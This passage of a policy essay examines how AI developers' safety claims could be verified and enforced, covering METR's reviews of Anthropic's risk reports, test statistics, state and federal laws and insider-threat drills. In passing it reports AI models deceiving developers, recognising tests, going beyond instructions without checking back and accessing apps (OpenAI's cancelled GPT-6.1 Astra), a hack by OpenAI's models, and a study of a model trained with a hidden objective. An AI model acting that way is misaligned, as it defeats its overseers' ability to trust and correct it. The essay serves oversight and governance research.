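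In October METR, the research group that keeps the list of safety frameworks, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than it did in that version.

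The review has its own limits. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about another danger, that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. Anthropic's best task-based tests of models' ability to speed up AI research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. METR had also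 reviewed the equivalent section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR had much better access in November than in October, but its readers did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help competitors.

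### What could a certificate state?

Based on METR's October evidence, a certifier could properly state that three named reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report and thought the risk from its models was low as of July 2026, mainly because of what the models couldn't do. The evidence would not justify certifying that the models were aligned. The certificate would need to lapse when Anthropic produced a more capable model, since the main reason for the conclusion would no longer hold.

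Broader statements need evidence that is harder to get.

| Statement on the certificate | Evidence it would need | Can certifiers get it now? |
|---|---|---|
| This version refused all 1,000 listed requests on 1 October | A record of the test | Yes |
| It refuses harmful requests in general | A valid test with varied requests that the model has never seen | In part |
| It behaves in use as it did in the test | Measurements from real use | Seldom, without the developer's help |
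| It has no hidden aims that could cause serious harm | A method that reliably finds such aims | No |

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 trials the limit is about 0.3%, which could still mean about 3,000 failures in a million harmful requests. This limit also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what users will send.

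Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra thinks outside evaluators should instead investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring lenient ones.

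A certificate condenses the evidence into a verdict. This is convenient for a buyer comparing photocopiers, because photocopier makers and testers agree on what to measure. For a frontier model, the reasoning behind the verdict is more useful than the verdict itself.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Imperfect tests still find real faults. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model did not quite meet the bar for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

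OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive. The company had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 was another test that exposed dangerous behaviour, though partly by accident and to the detriment of outsiders.

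Both cases are failures, and a failure usually provides more information than a pass. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and a test wrongly fails 5% of sound models. The table shows the chance that a model is faulty given its test result, for two such tests. One detects 60% of faulty models and the other detects only 20%, perhaps because many faulty models recognise the test.

| Result | Test detects 60% of faults | Test detects 20% of faults |
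|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | 10% |
| Model fails | 57% | 31% |
| Model passes | 4.5% | 8.6% |

Even the weak test is worth running, because a failure triples the estimated chance of a fault and gives the developer good reason to stop. But a pass hardly changes that estimate, so a certificate that records a pass is weak evidence that the system is safe.

The GPT-6.1 case also depended on OpenAI's goodwill, since outsiders probably would not have known if OpenAI had released the model anyway. Outsiders also can't tell how narrowly OpenAI's other models passed.

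### What a test should show before a standard relies on it

pawn002's colour tool relied on a contrast formula that passed some unreadable text. pawn002 argues that before anyone relies on an AI evaluation, it should have caught the fault it is meant to find. It should also work for the people most at risk, such as disabled people who depend on an AI assistant, and not only for the average user.

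Researchers can check whether a safety test detects faults by planting one in a model. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three teams, which could examine the model's inner workings and training data, found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, so detecting planted faults is a minimum requirement for a test. The test should also pass models known to be sound, or developers will learn to ignore it.

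Volkswagen's cars would have failed any rule that required their emissions on the road to match those in the laboratory. For AI, an evaluator could compare a model's test results with a sample of its real conversations, while protecting users' privacy. A large difference would count against both the test and the model. The test's designers should also show that it doesn't just measure general ability, by comparing models of similar ability whose developers have taken different amounts of care over safety.

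A standard needs results that another laboratory can reproduce. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the model, its settings and instructions, and any AI system that scores the answers. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or a more lenient scorer. The standard should also require a margin of error, since nine bad runs out of 43 are consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

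Some of the questions should stay secret, and the evaluator should replace them regularly, so that developers can't train on them. Secrecy makes outside criticism harder, but evaluators can publish questions once they retire them. pawn002 also proposes expiry dates for benchmarks and a named procedure for replacing one when better evidence appears. Once a benchmark is written into contracts and regulations, replacing it means changing all of them, as the slow revision of the contrast formula has shown.

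## What would get AI safety guidance followed?

Developers would be most likely to follow AI safety guidance if a government or major customer could refuse their models and an assessor they neither chose nor paid could inspect their work. Both conditions are rare today. The methods that changed practice on the web relied on circumstances that AI safety mostly lacks.

### Where the comparison with the web fails

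The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of developers of the most capable AI models at roughly five. This small number helps because a regulator could inspect every developer each year, which no privacy or accessibility authority could do for millions of websites.

Most of the other differences make AI safety guidance less likely to be followed. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish qualities that outsiders can detect through repeated observation, such as bias, from "Potemkin attributes", which only insiders can know about. How thoroughly a company tested a model before release and how secure the model's weights are are both Potemkin attributes, so no scanner can survey them from outside.

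A browser checks a site's certificate before it displays the page. No software makes a comparable check on AI models, and a customer's program accepts whatever text a model returns. Developers could attach a signed test certificate to each model, but the signature would prove only that someone had tested the model.

A single failure can also matter far more in AI safety than in web accessibility. Every accessible web page helps somebody, so a 98% success rate would be excellent for WCAG. But suppose each of five AI developers independently has a 98% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The stakes justify spending much more on checking each developer than anyone would spend on checking a website.

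### Who could refuse an unsafe model?

A gatekeeper has to detect failures, withstand the consequences of refusing, and not lose out to a more lenient rival. Each candidate gatekeeper in AI falls short on at least one of these requirements.

**Cloud providers** rent out the computers that most developers need. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but only after newspapers reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Refusing leading AI developers would be harder, because the big cloud companies have invested in them. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic.

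**App stores** can remove a chatbot's app, but people can still use most chatbots through a website. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people. Both apps stayed in the stores. xAI restricted the image feature that month, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

**Insurers** lose money when their customers cause harm, so they have a good reason to check whether customers follow safety guidance. So far, some have chosen to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to business policies that excludes claims over generative AI. A start-up called AIUC instead links insurance for AI agents to its own standard. But insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and a catastrophe could cost more than any policy would pay.

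**Government buyers** don't always use their large budgets to promote safety. In early 2026 the US Defense Department moved to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not lift its ban on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Governments have more power over developers when they control releases. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal shows that a government can block even a leading developer's models, but this power can't get guidance followed unless developers know which guidance they have to meet.

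### Safe defaults

Safe defaults work well against known technical faults. Opening a model file in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, used to risk running malicious code hidden inside it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has blocked such code unless the programmer chooses to trust the file. Anyone who upgrades is protected, even if they don't know about the danger.

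People are less likely to keep a default that slows them down. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it changes files or runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have been supervising it differently.

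Good defaults in tools could reach the thousands of firms that build products on other companies' models, but they do little to constrain the frontier developers, who write many of those tools themselves.

### What software can check

ZLint could test certificates because each of its tests was based on a precise written rule. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) describe what checking an AI rule this way requires: a law, a standard with detailed requirements, an agreed test procedure, tools to run the test, and a certification system. They found much of this in place for fairness, but most countries had no legal duty to report AI incidents, no shared categories for them, and no standard procedure for reporting them.

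For frontier safety, software can currently check little more than whether a document exists and when it appeared. Even this has some value. In September 2026, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the omission may have broken California law. An outsider could see that a report was missing, but could not have checked whether a published report was true.

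### Public scores

Published scores can make companies disclose more, at least for a while. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates AI developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because the researchers asked companies for unpublished information and then released it. By the end of 2025 the average had fallen to about 40.

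The fall doesn't necessarily mean the same companies became more secretive, because the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, the index measures disclosure, not safety.

### Changing who hires the auditor

The experiment in Gujarat made auditors more honest by assigning them at random, paying them from a central fund and re-checking their work. A similar fund for AI audits would be easy to afford. Auditing five developers at $10 million each would cost $50 million a year.

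Most current plans don't change the incentives. The companies that signed the White House Accord must hire auditors by 31 December, but they will choose and pay those auditors themselves. A draft federal law from June 2026 would have required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to license the auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry group NetChoice objected to the risk to trade secrets. Licensing would keep out unqualified auditors, but many auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they risked losing their licences.

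With so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. It also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment would be weak if CAISI lacked the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A publicly funded assessor can expose dangerous behaviour, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5. No experiment has tested whether such assessments make developers more careful.

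### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, tells large developers to write safety rules and then holds them to those rules. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), each company must:

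- publish a framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the protection of unreleased weights from insiders, and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any important change within 30 days along with the reasons for it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release of each new frontier model;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework.

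The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the state, which matters because they can see violations that outsiders can't.

Late safety reports, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, are now easier to challenge. But the law doesn't count releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still delay its report by calling the first version experimental.

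A more serious weakness of SB 53 is that it rewards vague promises. It sets no minimum level of safety, and every precise figure a company adds to its framework is one more thing the state can sue over. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and a ten-person security team could cost more each year.

It is hard to tell how far SB 53 has changed what companies do, because the leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, in its first year, the law did not cover a hack by OpenAI's models, which its author, Scott Wiener, considers a mistake. Most of the incidents companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a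 catastrophe more likely. The June federal draft didn't limit reporting to incidents that caused actual harm, but it left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California has taken legal action against OpenAI anyway. In September, its attorney general subpoenaed the company during a formal investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November he sued, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The case could show whether false safety claims lead to penalties, as accessiBe's false claims did.

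New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Rewards for following a standard

SB 53 also lets developers opt in to federal guidance. California's Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal document on incident reporting if it is at least as strict as state law. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. After that declaration, the developer satisfies the state's reporting rules by following the document and breaks state law if it doesn't.

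Some laws offer protection from liability instead. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it also substantially complies with NIST's risk guidance for generative AI or a similar framework.

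Like a threat of refusal, such protection gives a company a financial reason to conform only if conforming costs less than the losses it expects to avoid, so it matters little to a company that doesn't expect anyone to sue it successfully. If the protection is complete, the company gains nothing by doing more than the standard requires. Judges may also accept paperwork as proof of good practice, as American courts did in discrimination cases. It would be safer for courts to presume that a conforming company had taken reasonable care, but let victims show otherwise. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes blanket protection for severe harms, and notes that the framework it examined had yet to turn liability into a workable standard.

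### Three proposals in Congress

In December 2026 members of the US Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
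| Binding federal safety standards | No | Release requires approval | Yes |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would put the government's current control over releases into law. The SAFE AI Act would change auditors' incentives the most, because its evaluators would work for the government. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would make protection from liability more valuable. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

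All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe their bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

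### Rewriting the insider-threat promise

In 2023 the companies promised the White House "a robust insider threat detection program" to protect model weights. The promise didn't define "robust" or name anyone to check. A version that someone could enforce might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every copy of the weights of any unreleased model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including partial or compressed copies and those on rented servers. The rule covers everyone with access, including security administrators, contractors and AI agents. |
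| Evidence | A list of all copies, a list of who can reach them and why, access logs that administrators can't alter, and the results of 20 drills a year. In each drill, a trusted insider tries to copy a decoy file. |
| Checker | An assessor whom the regulator appoints and pays from a levy on developers. The assessor designs the drills and doesn't warn the security team. |
| Re-check | A second assessor repeats four randomly chosen drills and searches for copies missing from the list. |
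| Consequence | A developer that stops fewer than 18 of the 20 attempts has 30 days to fix the problem. If it fails again, the regulator publishes the result, and the developer may not train a larger model until it passes. |

This version includes the administrators because they could do the most damage. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders of this kind from the scope of its own security standard in May 2025. The drills let an assessor measure how well a programme works, which is otherwise hidden. But 20 drills is a small sample, and a programme that stops only 80% of attempts would still pass about one year in five.

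A company could also meet the requirement on paper without protecting its weights much better. It could record a reason for hundreds of researchers to have access, which would complete the list without restricting anyone. Its security team could learn to recognise the decoys and watch only for those, as Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test. Even an honest team might be good at stopping the sudden, large transfers in the drills but miss an employee who copied the weights in small pieces over several months.

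Assessors could respond by varying the drills and rejecting weak reasons for access, but they would have to use judgement, and companies would dispute their decisions. The logs from stricter monitoring could also help a company identify an employee who had warned the state about a danger. The requirement should therefore forbid that use, even though SB 53 already bans retaliation.

### The case against writing standards early

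Some critics fear that early standards will lock in weak methods. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". WCAG's contrast formula and NIST's encryption guideline support this view, since both stayed in place after better knowledge was available. In an AI example from Cihon and colleagues, a standard requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups well. Once a better dataset appears, the requirement could leave their systems worse than they need to be.

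Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later.

Scheduled revision would make a standard less likely to lock in outdated methods. Cihon and colleagues recommend emphasising lasting requirements, such as training for developers, and updating the technical ones as AI changes. A standard could put its test methods in a separate annex that expires after a set period, such as a year. If a method expired without renewal, companies would still have a general duty to use a sound one, so they could not escape the rule by delaying its revision. The annex should also accept new methods unless there is a reason to forbid them, which would avoid NIST's problem with ChaCha20-Poly1305. California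 has a weaker arrangement. From January 2027, a state department must review SB 53's main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

Another objection is that established companies will write rules that suit themselves. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The experts also come from a small professional community. Of the 13 people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

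Rules could also be too demanding for new companies to meet, which would protect the companies already in the market. SB 53 limits this risk by exempting smaller companies from most of its duties. Excluding industry from drafting standards would leave out many of the people who understand the systems. A more practical approach would be to publish the employer of everyone who drafts a standard, pay independent experts to take part, and let a public body decide how much risk is acceptable.

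The hardest objection to answer is that requirements people can check will crowd out more important ones. IAB Europe's penalties for faulty web addresses show how easily this happens. An AI company could likewise put its effort into reports and drills and neglect the question of whether its models have dangerous aims, which no test can yet settle.

A company can neglect the difficult questions with or without checkable requirements, so leaving those requirements out wouldn't solve this. A regulator could instead reserve part of every assessment for questions that have no pass mark. Assessors would examine the company's evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, and publish their reasons and disagreements. The company would have to respond publicly before its next release.
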